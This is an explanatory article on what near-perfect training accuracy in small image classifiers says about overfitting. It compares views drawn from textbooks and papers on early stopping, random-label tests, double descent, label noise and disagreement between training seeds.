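# Near-perfect training accuracy in small image classifiers: what it says about overfitting, and what dropout and class balancing can show

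## Training accuracy, held-out accuracy and overfitting

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on example pictures that people have already labelled. Training accuracy is the share of those pictures that the trained network labels correctly. It is often close to 100% when there are only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and people who build classifiers disagree about what that means. Some think the network has memorized its examples and will do badly on other pictures, while others see nothing unusual in such a score.

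In the thread *Severe Overfitting with ResNet18 on Small Dataset Despite Regularization*, on the forum of the neural network library PyTorch, a user describes a typical case. The task was to identify which of 50 artists had made a picture, with 5,311 images in all. The rules didn't allow starting from weights already trained on a larger collection, so the user trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, from scratch. Training accuracy quickly reached 99%, but accuracy on images outside the training set was "stuck way lower". The user tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, weight decay, which penalises large weights, and a smaller network, but none of these closed the gap. Someone replied that ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, while the dataset has only roughly 100 images per artist.

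The post mixes two complaints. The first is that 99% training accuracy looks bad beside a much lower figure. The second would be that the network labels new pictures less accurately than another network could after training on the same 5,311 images. Accuracy on new pictures matters most to anyone who wants to match pictures to the right artist, but the user didn't report it, so a reader cannot tell whether dropout or the smaller network raised it, lowered it or left it unchanged.

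### What training does

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. It slides small filters, typically 3 by 3 pixels, across the grid and computes a weighted sum at each position. The weights determine what a filter responds to, perhaps an edge at some angle or a patch of colour. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, so their filters respond to combinations of these features, such as a texture or an ear. Between layers, max-pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

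A convolutional layer needs relatively few weights because it applies the same filters at every position in a picture. Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, calculate that a first layer of 64 filters needs 1,792 weights, while a layer connecting every value in a 32-by-32 colour picture to 512 units needs more than 1.57 million. Even a small classifier can have far more weights than training pictures. The cat-and-dog classifier in *Image classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, has five convolutional layers and 1,569,089 weights. It trains on 2,000 pictures, so it has nearly 800 weights per picture.

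Training starts from random weights. The software takes a batch of pictures, compares the network's probabilities with the correct labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch. One pass through all the training pictures is an epoch. The textbook's network is trained for 50 epochs, so it processes each of its 2,000 training pictures 50 times.

### Loss and accuracy

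Training does not push down the number of mistakes directly. That number jumps from one whole value to the next and gives no direction in which to shift a weight. The usual substitute is cross-entropy loss. For one picture it is

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If p is 1, the loss is 0; if p is 0.5, it is 0.69; if p is 0.01, it is 4.61. The loss for a whole set of pictures is the average.

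Loss on held-out pictures can rise while accuracy stays the same. For example, a network that distinguishes only cats and dogs might be tested on a photograph of a dog that was not in the training set. After five epochs it assigns 0.55 to cat and 0.45 to dog, so it wrongly predicts cat, and the loss is 0.80. Five epochs later the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The prediction is still cat, so this is one mistake in the accuracy calculation both times, but the loss is now 4.61. If 20 out of 100 new pictures change this way, while the probability of the correct class rises from 0.60 to 0.95 on the other 80, the average loss rises from 0.57 to 0.96 and accuracy stays at 80%.

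Real training runs look much like this. Erkek and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, and set aside 5,000 of the training pictures as a check. These are four of their ten epochs, which they number from zero:

| Epoch | Training loss | Loss on the 5,000 | Accuracy on the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 1.50 | 44.0% |
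| 4 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 73.7% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 74.8% |
| 9 | 0.16 | 1.13 | 73.6% |

Between epochs 4 and 9, the loss on the 5,000 pictures rises by almost half, while the number classified correctly changes by three or four. Erkek and colleagues read the curves as overfitting and recommend stopping around epoch 6. Accuracy alone gives little evidence of damage. The number correct falls by about 60 in 5,000 from the best epoch to the last, and they say a rigorous version would repeat the run with several seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

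Accuracy on new pictures can improve even while the loss on them gets worse. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on a version of the same collection with 100 classes, and its error on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on them rose. They argue that once a network labels nearly every training picture correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by making its probabilities more extreme, which makes it overconfident on new pictures too. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that language models' scores on multiple-choice tests likewise kept improving after their loss on held-out text began to rise.

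In *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*, Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022) collected misconceptions from their own courses, including judging overfitting by accuracy. Their checklist compares only losses. Comparing losses seems right for a classifier whose probabilities somebody will use, such as a screening tool that passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Where people read only the label, a rising held-out loss is not yet harmful, and stopping Guo's network at its lowest loss would have lowered its accuracy by about two points.

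### Images kept out of training

Held-out images are labelled pictures that the training procedure never uses to adjust weights. The textbook divides its 5,000 cats and dogs into 2,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The validation set is used to decide when to stop training, how much dropout to use and which network to keep. Each of these choices slightly inflates the validation accuracy. Deep Learning with Python's *Fundamentals of ML* calls this an information leak, because repeated adjusting and checking fits the settings to the validation pictures even though the network never trains on them. The test set avoids this leak only if it isn't used until all the choices have been made.

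The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on held-out images. In the cat-and-dog example, training accuracy nears 100% and validation accuracy peaks around 80%, so the gap is about 20 points. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the gap strictly concerns all the images the network could ever be given, and that a test set only estimates it, with a precision that depends on the number of test images. The training accuracy that software prints during an epoch is usually measured with dropout on and while the weights are still changing. Dropout can push it below the validation accuracy, so a fair comparison requires measuring the finished network with dropout off.

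### High fit, a large gap and harm

People use "overfitting" to mean high training accuracy, a large gap between training and held-out accuracy, or a classifier that has become worse on new images. A classifier can have high training accuracy without a large gap, and a large gap without having become worse on new images.

High training accuracy does not show how far accuracy will fall on held-out data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks to 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. On the test images, a convolutional network called Inception reached 85.75% accuracy, while a network without convolutions reached 52.39%. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli found that their students' most common misconception was diagnosing overfitting from the training loss alone.

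A large gap does not show that anything has gone wrong, either. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, divide a typical run into stages. Early on, the training and test losses both fall, but the training loss falls faster, so the gap widens while the network is still improving on new pictures. The test loss starts to rise only later. They propose reversing the direction of training whenever the training loss drops below a chosen level, which improved results on new pictures in their experiments. A network trained this way can still label every training picture correctly, so the method can improve results on new pictures without lowering training accuracy.

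The gap between training and held-out accuracy can also shrink without the classifier becoming more accurate on new images. For example, heavy dropout might lower a network's training accuracy from 100% to 85% and leave its held-out accuracy at 80%, which cuts the gap from 20 points to 5. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the gap matters only to the extent that it prevents a lower error on new data, and that the best predictive models often do far better on their training data than on held-out data.

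Published definitions of overfitting differ. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* uses the word for a large gap between training and held-out performance. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reserves it for cases where reducing the training error too far makes the test error rise, and illustrates this with a curve bent through every data point, including the noise. *Forget Me Not* (2025) also defines it by test performance, counting a network as overfitted if its test accuracy at some earlier epoch was at least as high as at the end. This definition compares only epochs of the same run, and it uses only overall accuracy. The same paper finds that networks whose overall accuracy never drops still end up mislabelling some test images that they had classified correctly earlier.

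For someone who will use the classifier, it is more useful to define overfitting more broadly than that formula does, as fitting the training images in a way that makes predictions on new images worse than they could have been. Judging this requires a comparison, either with an earlier epoch or with another way of training on the same pictures. The cat-and-dog example allows the second comparison. The first network scored 78.6% on the test set, even after going back to the epoch with the lowest validation loss. A new network, trained with dropout on randomly flipped, rotated and zoomed versions of the same 2,000 pictures, scored 83.9%. So the pictures allowed better predictions than stopping early had produced. The textbook made both changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed, and it warns that repeat runs can differ by a few points.

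Memorisation is a separate issue. A network has memorised a training picture if it gets the picture right only because that picture, with its label, was in the training set. The textbook demonstrates this by shuffling the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Training loss still goes down, but validation accuracy stays at 10%, the level of guessing. With true labels, a network may memorise only some pictures. It may get an ordinary dog right because it trained on other dogs, but an odd-looking one only because it trained on that photograph. A formal memorisation score compares networks trained with and without a given picture.

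The last term is regularisation, which includes dropout and weight decay. Deep Learning with Python describes such techniques as ones that "actively impede the model's ability to fit perfectly to the training data". By that description, the forum user's training accuracy, still at 99%, suggests that the dropout did not work. Ishida and colleagues use a definition based on purpose, in which regularisation is any change meant to lower the error on new data rather than the training error. Under that definition, the 99% does not show whether the dropout worked.

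### Three readings of the same number

Many textbooks treat near-perfect training accuracy on a small set as a warning, since a network with hundreds of weights per image has probably memorised the images. Other researchers think the figure is of little use by itself, because good and bad networks alike reach 100%. A third group holds that some memorisation is useful, because a new image of a rare kind may resemble only one or two training examples. All three use held-out images, but the first group diagnoses overfitting from the gap between training and held-out accuracy, the second looks only at held-out accuracy, and the third asks whether the held-out set contains enough rare images for the benefit to show. The first group expects dropout to cure memorisation, the second treats it as one more setting to try, and the third thinks it may harm accuracy on rare cases. They also disagree about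 class balancing, which makes rare classes count for more in training, for instance by repeating their images. It could help the network learn rare classes better, push it to memorise the few examples it has, or merely move its mistakes from the rare classes to the common ones.

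## The view that near-perfect training accuracy is a warning

Small image datasets contain accidental features. In a few hundred photographs of cats and dogs, most of the dogs may happen to be on grass, one cat may be mislabeled "dog", and every picture has its own pixel noise. A network with hundreds of weights per picture can use all of this to classify its training pictures correctly, but little of it helps with new photographs. Google's *ML Practicum*, a free course on image classification, similarly describes an overfit model as one "so tuned to the specifics of the training data" that it fails on new examples.

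One old method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, shows the problem clearly. It stores the labelled pictures and gives each new picture the label of the stored one it most resembles. Its training accuracy is 100% as long as no two stored pictures are identical, because each picture most resembles itself. This would be true even if somebody had assigned the labels at random.

Suppose now that cats and dogs look so different that a picture's closest neighbours always show the same animal, but one stored label in ten is wrong. The classifier copies a wrong label to one new picture in ten. If it instead takes a majority vote among the five closest neighbours, it goes wrong only when at least three of the five labels are wrong, which happens for fewer than one new picture in a hundred. Voting therefore cuts errors on new pictures about tenfold, even though it lowers training accuracy from 100%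 to about 90% by overruling most of the wrong labels.

### Bias, variance and capacity

Statisticians describe this trade-off in terms of bias and variance. Both are defined over many classifiers, each trained on a different training set of the same size from the same source. Bias is the error that remains in the classifiers' average prediction because the method is too rigid to follow the true pattern. Variance is how much their predictions for the same picture differ from one training set to the next. When the prediction is a number, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance plus noise that no method can remove. The sum is more complicated for labels, but the same idea applies.

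Voting among five neighbours lowers the variance, but voting among 900 neighbours in a collection of 1,000 would raise the bias badly, since most of the collection would vote on every picture. In the classical account, error on new pictures therefore falls and then rises as a model becomes more flexible. A model that fits a small, noisy sample perfectly is probably past the point of lowest error. More training pictures reduce the variance, so the warning applies most strongly to small collections.

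Learning theory puts the same worry into a guarantee. Take a problem with two classes and n training pictures drawn at random, and consider every classifier that a network could become under any setting of its weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of them satisfy

true error ≤ training error + R + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where the true error is the share of mistakes on all the pictures the source could produce. R measures how well this family of classifiers can fit random labels. To find it, assign labels to the n pictures by coin toss, pick the classifier in the family that fits them best, and take twice its accuracy minus one. Then average over many tosses and many samples. If the best classifier typically gets 60% of 2,000 random labels right, R is 0.2. At 95% confidence the last term is about 0.03, so a training error of zero guarantees a true error of at most 23%.

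If a family of classifiers can fit any labels, R is 1 and the right-hand side exceeds 100%. Common image networks can do this, so the formula guarantees nothing about their true error, however low their training error. The true error may still be low, but a perfect fit is no evidence of that, because the network could have fitted any labels.

A perfect training score also cannot separate good classifiers from poor ones, as the CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues showed. Birchfield (2026) compares a convolutional network with one without convolutions on telling a plus sign from a circle in 16-by-16 pictures. The comparison appears in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes with runnable code that an AI model largely wrote under Birchfield's direction. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, where the shapes appeared only near the centre. On pictures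 with the shapes near the corners, the convolutional network scored 100% and the other 73.3%. This is a harsher test than held-out pictures from the same source would be, because neither network had seen shapes in those positions during training.

### Twelve training images

Birchfield then made the task much harder by cutting the training set to 12 pictures and adding noise to every pixel. The validation set had 150 pictures, large for such an experiment, so its results are fairly steady. Training ran for 400 epochs.

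The finished network correctly labelled all 12 training pictures and 109 of the 150 validation pictures (72.7%). Guessing would give about 50%. Training loss fell steadily towards zero, while validation loss fell to a minimum of 0.456 at epoch 277 and then climbed to 0.573 by the end. That final loss was still better than the 0.69 a network would get by always assigning 50% to plus and 50% to circle.

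While both curves fall, the network is learning patterns that also occur in pictures outside the training set. When training loss keeps falling and validation loss levels off, further changes to the weights help only with the training pictures. When validation loss starts to rise, those changes are making the network worse on new pictures. This upturn is the sign to look for, rather than a growing gap between the curves. With so few pictures, the exact epoch where validation loss is lowest would probably change with a different random seed.

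According to Birchfield, every epoch after the minimum made the network more confidently wrong about pictures it hadn't seen. The loss curve supports that, but it doesn't show that the network labelled fewer pictures correctly. Birchfield tracked validation loss at every epoch but reports validation accuracy only for the finished network, so the final 72.7% could be higher or lower than the accuracy at epoch 277.

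A different comparison shows that the network could have done better. Birchfield made 20 randomly flipped and slightly rotated copies of each of the 12 pictures and trained on those, which raised validation accuracy to 95.3%. Weight decay on its own, without the extra pictures, raised it to 84.0%. Pluses and circles are close to an ideal case for flipping and rotating, since a rotated circle is still a circle, so gains this large are unlikely on photographs. But training accuracy was 100% in all three runs, so treating it as a warning would have been correct for the first network but would have applied equally to the one that scored 95.3%.

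### Early stopping

An old remedy for a rising validation loss is to restore the weights from before it rose. After each epoch, the software computes the validation loss and saves the weights if the loss is a new low. If a set number of epochs, called the patience, passes without a new low, the software ends the run and restores the saved weights. With a patience of 50, Birchfield's run would have ended at epoch 327 and returned the weights from epoch 277, provided it had not already gone 50 epochs without a new low.

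In classical theory, stopping early can help because weights start as small random numbers and each epoch moves them a limited distance. A short run can therefore reach fewer classifiers than a long one, much as a small network can represent fewer than a large one. Stopping early also leaves many training pictures imperfectly fitted, which on this view is an advantage if some of their details are noise.

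The result also depends on which validation number the software watches, because the lowest loss and the highest accuracy can occur at different epochs.

### When the loss rises and the accuracy does not

A network can make all its probabilities more extreme by multiplying every class score by the same number greater than 1. The labels don't change, because the highest score stays highest. Suppose a two-class network gives its chosen label a probability of 0.88 on every picture. If training doubles the scores, that probability rises to 0.98. The loss on a correctly labelled picture falls from 0.13 to 0.02, while the loss on a wrongly labelled one rises from 2.13 to 4.02. The increase from one wrong label therefore cancels the decrease from about 17 correct ones.

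Training keeps pushing the scores higher even after the classifier gets every training picture right, as Guo and colleagues pointed out. On validation pictures, doubling the scores raises the loss if the classifier gets more than about one in 18 wrong, as almost any classifier trained on a small collection does.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split the validation loss into two parts. Calibration error is the part that correcting the predicted probabilities after training could remove. Refinement error is the part that would remain after the best possible correction, and it reflects how well the network separates the classes. When they trained a ResNet-18 on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images, the two errors reached their lowest points at different epochs. They left out weight decay to make this effect stronger. At the epoch with the lowest total loss,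 the network was already overconfident but still getting better at telling the classes apart.

They then measured how this affects test accuracy. They trained two networks ten times each on three image datasets, for 300 epochs, and kept 10% of the training images for validation. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss scored 94.6% on the test set, and those from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy scored 95.1%. The wider network showed the same half-point difference. On the other two datasets, one with 100 classes and one of house numbers, the choice of epoch changed accuracy by 0.2 points or less.

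On CIFAR-10, stopping at the highest accuracy gave slightly better probabilities than stopping at the lowest loss. Berta and colleagues corrected every network with temperature scaling, which multiplies the logarithms of all the probabilities by one number chosen on the validation set. After this correction, the ResNet-18 stopped by accuracy had a test loss of 0.155, compared with 0.161 for the one stopped by loss. The difference is small, even though CIFAR-10 is a large collection. In similar tests on tables of data, the advantage of stopping by refinement error became clear only at around 10,000 examples, 1,600 of them used for validation, and results on smaller sets were very noisy. With only a few hundred pictures, the validation set is unlikely to identify the best epoch reliably under any rule.

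So when validation loss rises while accuracy holds steady, the predicted probabilities have become worse, and temperature scaling can often correct much of the problem. Falling validation accuracy is worse because more labels are wrong, and temperature scaling cannot correct them since it never changes which class has the highest probability.

### Where accuracy does fall

Classical theory predicts falling test accuracy most clearly when the training labels contain errors, and researchers mostly find it in that case. A group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, after deliberately corrupting some of the training labels but leaving the test labels correct. *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge* (Stern and Weinshall, 2023) reports the accuracy after the last epoch. *On Local Overfitting and Forgetting in Deep Neural Networks*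 (Stern, Yaacoby and Weinshall, 2024) and the group's later paper *Forget Me Not* report it with early stopping.

| Wrong training labels | Last epoch (2023) | Early stopping (2024) | Early stopping (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 78.1% | 78.9% |
| 20%, changed at random | 65.4% | 68.2% | 65.2% |
| 40%, changed at random | 56.9% | 61.2% | 59.0% |
| 40%, swapped by a fixed rule | 49.4% | 51.5% | 50.0% |

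With correct labels, early stopping helps little or not at all. With 40% of the labels wrong, it helps in both papers, by half a point to four points. With 20% wrong, it helps in one paper but not in the other. The columns come from separate experiments, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

Early stopping is also imperfect here, because in the noisy runs test accuracy often rose, dipped while the network memorised the wrong labels, and then rose again. Stern and colleagues found that most of the test pictures gained in the second rise were ones the network had got wrong before, and that it never recovered many of the pictures lost in the dip. A network from any single epoch therefore gets some pictures wrong that it classifies correctly at another epoch. *Forget Me Not* describes a way of averaging the probabilities from several epochs, which reached 67.4% accuracy with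 40% of the labels changed at random, against 59.0% for the single early-stopped network.

### Local overfitting

Without label errors, overall accuracy on the standard collections rarely falls late in training. Stern and colleagues argue that harm can be present anyway, because an overall figure hides losses that gains elsewhere outweigh. They call this local overfitting. Their measure is the forget fraction, which for an epoch e is

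F = (test pictures right at epoch e but wrong at the end) / (all test pictures).

If L is the share of test pictures that a network got wrong at epoch e and right at the end, and F is the share it got right at epoch e and wrong at the end, then its final accuracy equals its accuracy at epoch e plus L minus F. A network whose accuracy rises from 70% halfway through training to 78% at the end could have an L of 8% and an F of zero, or an L of 13% and an F of 5%, with the same accuracy curve in both cases.

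The group computed the forget fraction for convolutional networks and for vision transformers, a newer design that compares patches of a picture with each other. They used CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the much larger ImageNet. Every network forgot some test pictures.

The forget fraction was larger in the conditions where classical theory predicts more overfitting. On ImageNet, three sizes of the convolutional network ConvNeXt all reached about 83% accuracy, within half a percentage point of each other, but the forget fraction grew with size. The group also trained ResNet-18 on between 10% and 90% of CIFAR-100's training images. The forget fraction was by far the largest at 10%, or about 5,000 images (50 per class). This setting is the closest to the small datasets where people worry about 99% training accuracy.

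Some of these errors could be borderline images whose predictions changed often during training and happened to be wrong at the end. But the group found that many of the images that ended up wrong had been right for much of training, and that many were last classified correctly within the same span of epochs. Flicker alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though these findings don't show how much of the forget fraction it accounts for.

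The gains from averaging in earlier epochs are a second piece of evidence. In *Forget Me Not*, combining the final network with earlier versions chosen by the forget fraction improved accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 points on ImageNet across four designs, and by 3 points on TinyImageNet. The largest ConvNeXt gained 1 point and the smallest gained nothing, which fits the idea that larger networks had more lost accuracy to recover.

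But averaging several different networks usually improves accuracy, even if none of them has forgotten anything. A fairer comparison uses the same number of earlier versions, taken at equal intervals. On ImageNet, these matched the chosen versions to within 0.1 points for two of the four designs and did clearly worse for the other two. So some of the gain comes from recovering lost pictures and some from averaging alone. Networks do lose pictures, but when the labels are correct, recovering them would probably add a few points of accuracy at most.

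### A reason to look, not a verdict

Google's definition depends on how a model does with new examples, and Birchfield infers the overfitting from the validation loss. The people who raise this warning do not claim that 100% training accuracy proves a classifier bad. They think a perfect training score is a reason to test the classifier on held-out pictures, and to distrust it if nobody has.

Lowering training accuracy is not a good goal in itself. Birchfield repeated the experiment with 40 photographs of cats and 40 of trucks, and averaged the results over three seeds. Without any remedy, the network reached 100% training accuracy and 78.8% validation accuracy. With a weight decay setting that turned out too strong, training accuracy fell to 94.6% and validation accuracy to 75.9%. Three seeds are too few to be sure that weight decay did damage, but anyone who took the lower training accuracy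 as a good sign would have chosen the network that did worse on new pictures.

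## The view that perfect training accuracy says little by itself

The case for giving training accuracy little weight rests mainly on 2016 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who trained standard image networks on random labels.

### The random-label test

Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks, with the same settings, on several altered versions of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In one version, they replaced every label with one drawn at random from the ten classes and kept it fixed throughout training. In others, they kept the labels and changed the images. For "shuffled pixels", they applied one random rearrangement of the pixels to every training and test image. For "random pixels", they drew a new rearrangement for each image, which destroys any pattern the images share.

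When labels are random, a picture of a frog is as likely to be labelled "truck" as anything else, so a network can get a training picture right only by memorising it. Zhang and colleagues found that networks fitted random labels almost perfectly and took only a few times longer than with the true labels, although they had expected training to fail or slow down badly. The networks could also fit pictures of pure noise.

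These are some of their results with true and random labels, all without weight decay:

| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, with randomly cropped pictures | True | 100% | 89.31% |
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet, an older convolutional network | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | True | 100% | 52.39% |
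| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so a good classifier, a mediocre one and a useless one can all have the same training score. The number of weights doesn't explain the differences either, since the small Inception network has 1.65 million and the fully connected one has 1.74 million.

The table also weakens the argument that a network with many weights per picture has probably memorised its pictures. The last row shows that Inception can memorise all 50,000 pictures. When trained on the true labels, it still classifies most new pictures correctly, which classical theory does not guarantee.

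Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only a share of the labels. As that share grew, test error climbed steadily towards 90%, but training accuracy stayed at 100%.

The test is easy to repeat on a small dataset by shuffling the labels and training the same network again. If training accuracy is again close to 100%, then 100% on the real labels is not evidence that the network learned anything beyond memorising the images. It also doesn't show that the network only memorised them, because the test measures what the network can memorise, not how it fit the real labels.

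Image classifiers will nearly always reach near-perfect training accuracy on small datasets. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n images of d numbers each. For 2,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 4,000 + 3,072 = 7,072 weights. The proof doesn't show that training will find the right weights, but most image classifiers have a hundred times as many as this example needs.

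### Double descent

Classical theory predicts that as a network grows, its error on new pictures falls and then rises. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) that the error often falls again as the network keeps growing. They trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths (the number of filters in each layer) on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with wrong labels on 15% of the training pictures.

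As networks became wider, test error first fell and then rose, as in the classical account. It peaked at about the width where a network could just fit the whole training set. Beyond that width, training error was already close to zero, but test error fell again as width increased. This pattern is called double descent.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation for the peak. A network just large enough to fit the training set has effectively one way to fit it, so a few wrong labels distort the whole classifier. A larger network can fit the same images in many ways, and training tends to find one where the wrong labels do less damage to other predictions.

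A toy model with one training example shows the same effect. The model predicts a number by multiplying one input by one weight, and the correct weight is 1. The example has an input of 0.05, but a measurement error has changed its label from 0.05 to 0.15. The only weight that fits is 3, so every later prediction is three times too large. If the model also has a second, irrelevant input with its own weight, and that input is 0.5 in this example, infinitely many pairs of weights fit. Zhang and colleagues showed that for linear models like this one, training that starts with all weights at zero ends at the pair with the smallest sum of squares, here about 0.03 and 0.30. On a new example with inputs 1 and 0.5, where the right answer is 1, the first model predicts 3 and the second predicts 0.18. The second model has learned almost nothing, as expected from a single example, but the measurement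 error affects its prediction much less.

Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error. Test error peaks when this number is about equal to the number of training examples. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again within a single run. Adding training images moves the peak towards larger networks. For some widths of a five-layer convolutional network, training on four times as many images did not reduce test error, because the extra images put the network close to the peak.

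Double descent also occurs in models other than neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces it with a linear model and traces it back to about three decades before its recent popularity.

### Is a smaller network better?

Because of double descent, the common advice to shrink a network that reaches 99% training accuracy is unreliable. A network that fits its training set easily is past the peak in test error, and making it somewhat smaller can move it back towards the peak and raise its test error. Making it much smaller may lower the error again or leave the network too weak for the task. Nakkiran and colleagues warn that when a network can only just fit its training set, small changes to its size or regularisation can have unexpected effects.

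Test error can rise to a peak as networks grow, and this peak is strongest when some labels are wrong. With correct labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found a flat stretch instead of a peak on CIFAR-10, but still found a peak on CIFAR-100. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) reports no double descent in test error without wrong labels. Early stopping also removes most of the effect, because it ends training before the network has fitted all the training data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) therefore argues that double descent matters little in practice, and adds that the number of weights may be a poor measure of a network's complexity.

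*An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (Zhouluo, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on network size when there are few training images. Zhouluo trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 without dropout, weight decay or data augmentation.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Test accuracy, 5,000 training pictures | Test accuracy, 50,000 training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
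| Fully connected | 2.1 | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| AlexNet | 35.9 | 55.7% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 64.0% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 60.9% | 87.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.2 | 59.1% | 86.4% |

With 5,000 pictures, the smallest ResNet did best, and ResNet-152 was about five points behind it. With 50,000, the order changed and the differences shrank. On CIFAR-100, where 5,000 pictures means 50 per class, ResNet-18 reached 28.1% and ResNet-152 only 16.9%. These results give some support for choosing a smaller network when pictures are scarce. But the smallest network in the table, the fully connected one, did worst of all, so the design mattered more than the number of weights.

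These figures are rough because Zhouluo used one seed and reported each network's best test accuracy over all epochs, which slightly overstates every network's accuracy. The two results don't contradict each other, because the ResNets differ in depth, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues varied the width.

*When Bigger is Worse* (2026) supports the same conclusion for object detection, where a network must also locate objects in a picture. Detection got worse as the number of weights per training picture rose from about 300 to about 80,000. Part of that trend must come from having less data, since the networks with the highest ratios were trained on only a tenth of the pictures.

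### Networks that memorise disagree with each other

A network's behaviour on new pictures might show whether it learned or memorised, even if its training accuracy can't. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, 20 with random labels and 20 on random pixels. Networks in each group had the same data and settings and differed only in their random starting weights.

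They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For each picture, this takes the average of the 20 networks' probabilities, computes the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of that average, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks:

JSD = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction).

If one network gives a picture a 100% probability of being a cat and another gives it a 100% probability of being a dog, their average is split evenly. The average is uncertain although neither network is, so the divergence is high. If both networks give cat and dog 50% each, the average is just as uncertain as they are, and the divergence is zero. The divergence therefore distinguishes disagreement between networks from uncertainty they share.

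The predictions of the networks trained on true labels stayed similar on both training and test images. The predictions of those trained on random labels diverged during memorisation, then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, these networks became increasingly confident and disagreed increasingly often, with accuracy near chance. On random pixels, they disagreed about as much as if each network had picked a class independently.

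This result shows that a memorising network's labels for new pictures depend on its random starting weights. A nearest-neighbour classifier also memorises its training set, but it gives each new picture the label of the most similar stored one, so two copies would always agree. If the networks had worked this way, with a shared measure of similarity, they would have agreed on the test set.

### Disagreement between seeds as a check

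The same idea can be used to estimate test error without any labels beyond the training set. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that when two networks differ only in their training seed, the share of new, unlabelled images they classify differently is close to their test error.

That is surprising, because two networks that are each wrong on 20% of pictures could disagree on anything from none of them, if they make identical mistakes, to 40%, if their mistakes never overlap. Jiang and colleagues proved that the two numbers are equal on average if the networks are well calibrated as a group. This means, roughly, that if 80% of all seeds label a picture "dog" and 20% label it "cat", then 80% of such pictures really are dogs. Take one of those pictures. Two random seeds disagree on it with probability

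2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

One random seed is wrong if it chose "dog" and the picture shows a cat, or the reverse, which has probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

In their experiments with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of house numbers, the test error of two networks trained on the same pictures was typically 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement. A disagreement of 20% would suggest an error of 20% to 26%. With only 2,000 training pictures from CIFAR-10, the networks got at least half of the test pictures wrong, and the error was within about 30% of the disagreement in either direction. A disagreement of 50% would then suggest an error between 35% and 65%. An estimate this rough can distinguish a poor classifier from a good one, but it can't show which of two similar networks is better.

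The check would detect the memorising networks of Attri and Guth. With ten classes, networks that make independent predictions disagree on about 90% of pictures, which is also about their error rate.

Agreement between networks trained with different seeds is misleading when they all make the same mistake. Suppose nearly every dog in a small training set is on grass. Each network may learn to associate grass with dogs, and then they will all label a cat on a lawn "dog". The same problem can occur with a rare class if every network assigns its pictures to a common class. Comparing seeds can reveal what the training set leaves undecided, but it can miss a bias in the training set because that bias affects every network.

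Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the guarantee depends on calibration. They found that calibration gets worse as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate matters most. Checking calibration on new pictures also takes labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper. They had themselves found that the estimate could fail when the new pictures came from a different source, for example when networks trained on photographs had to classify sketches.

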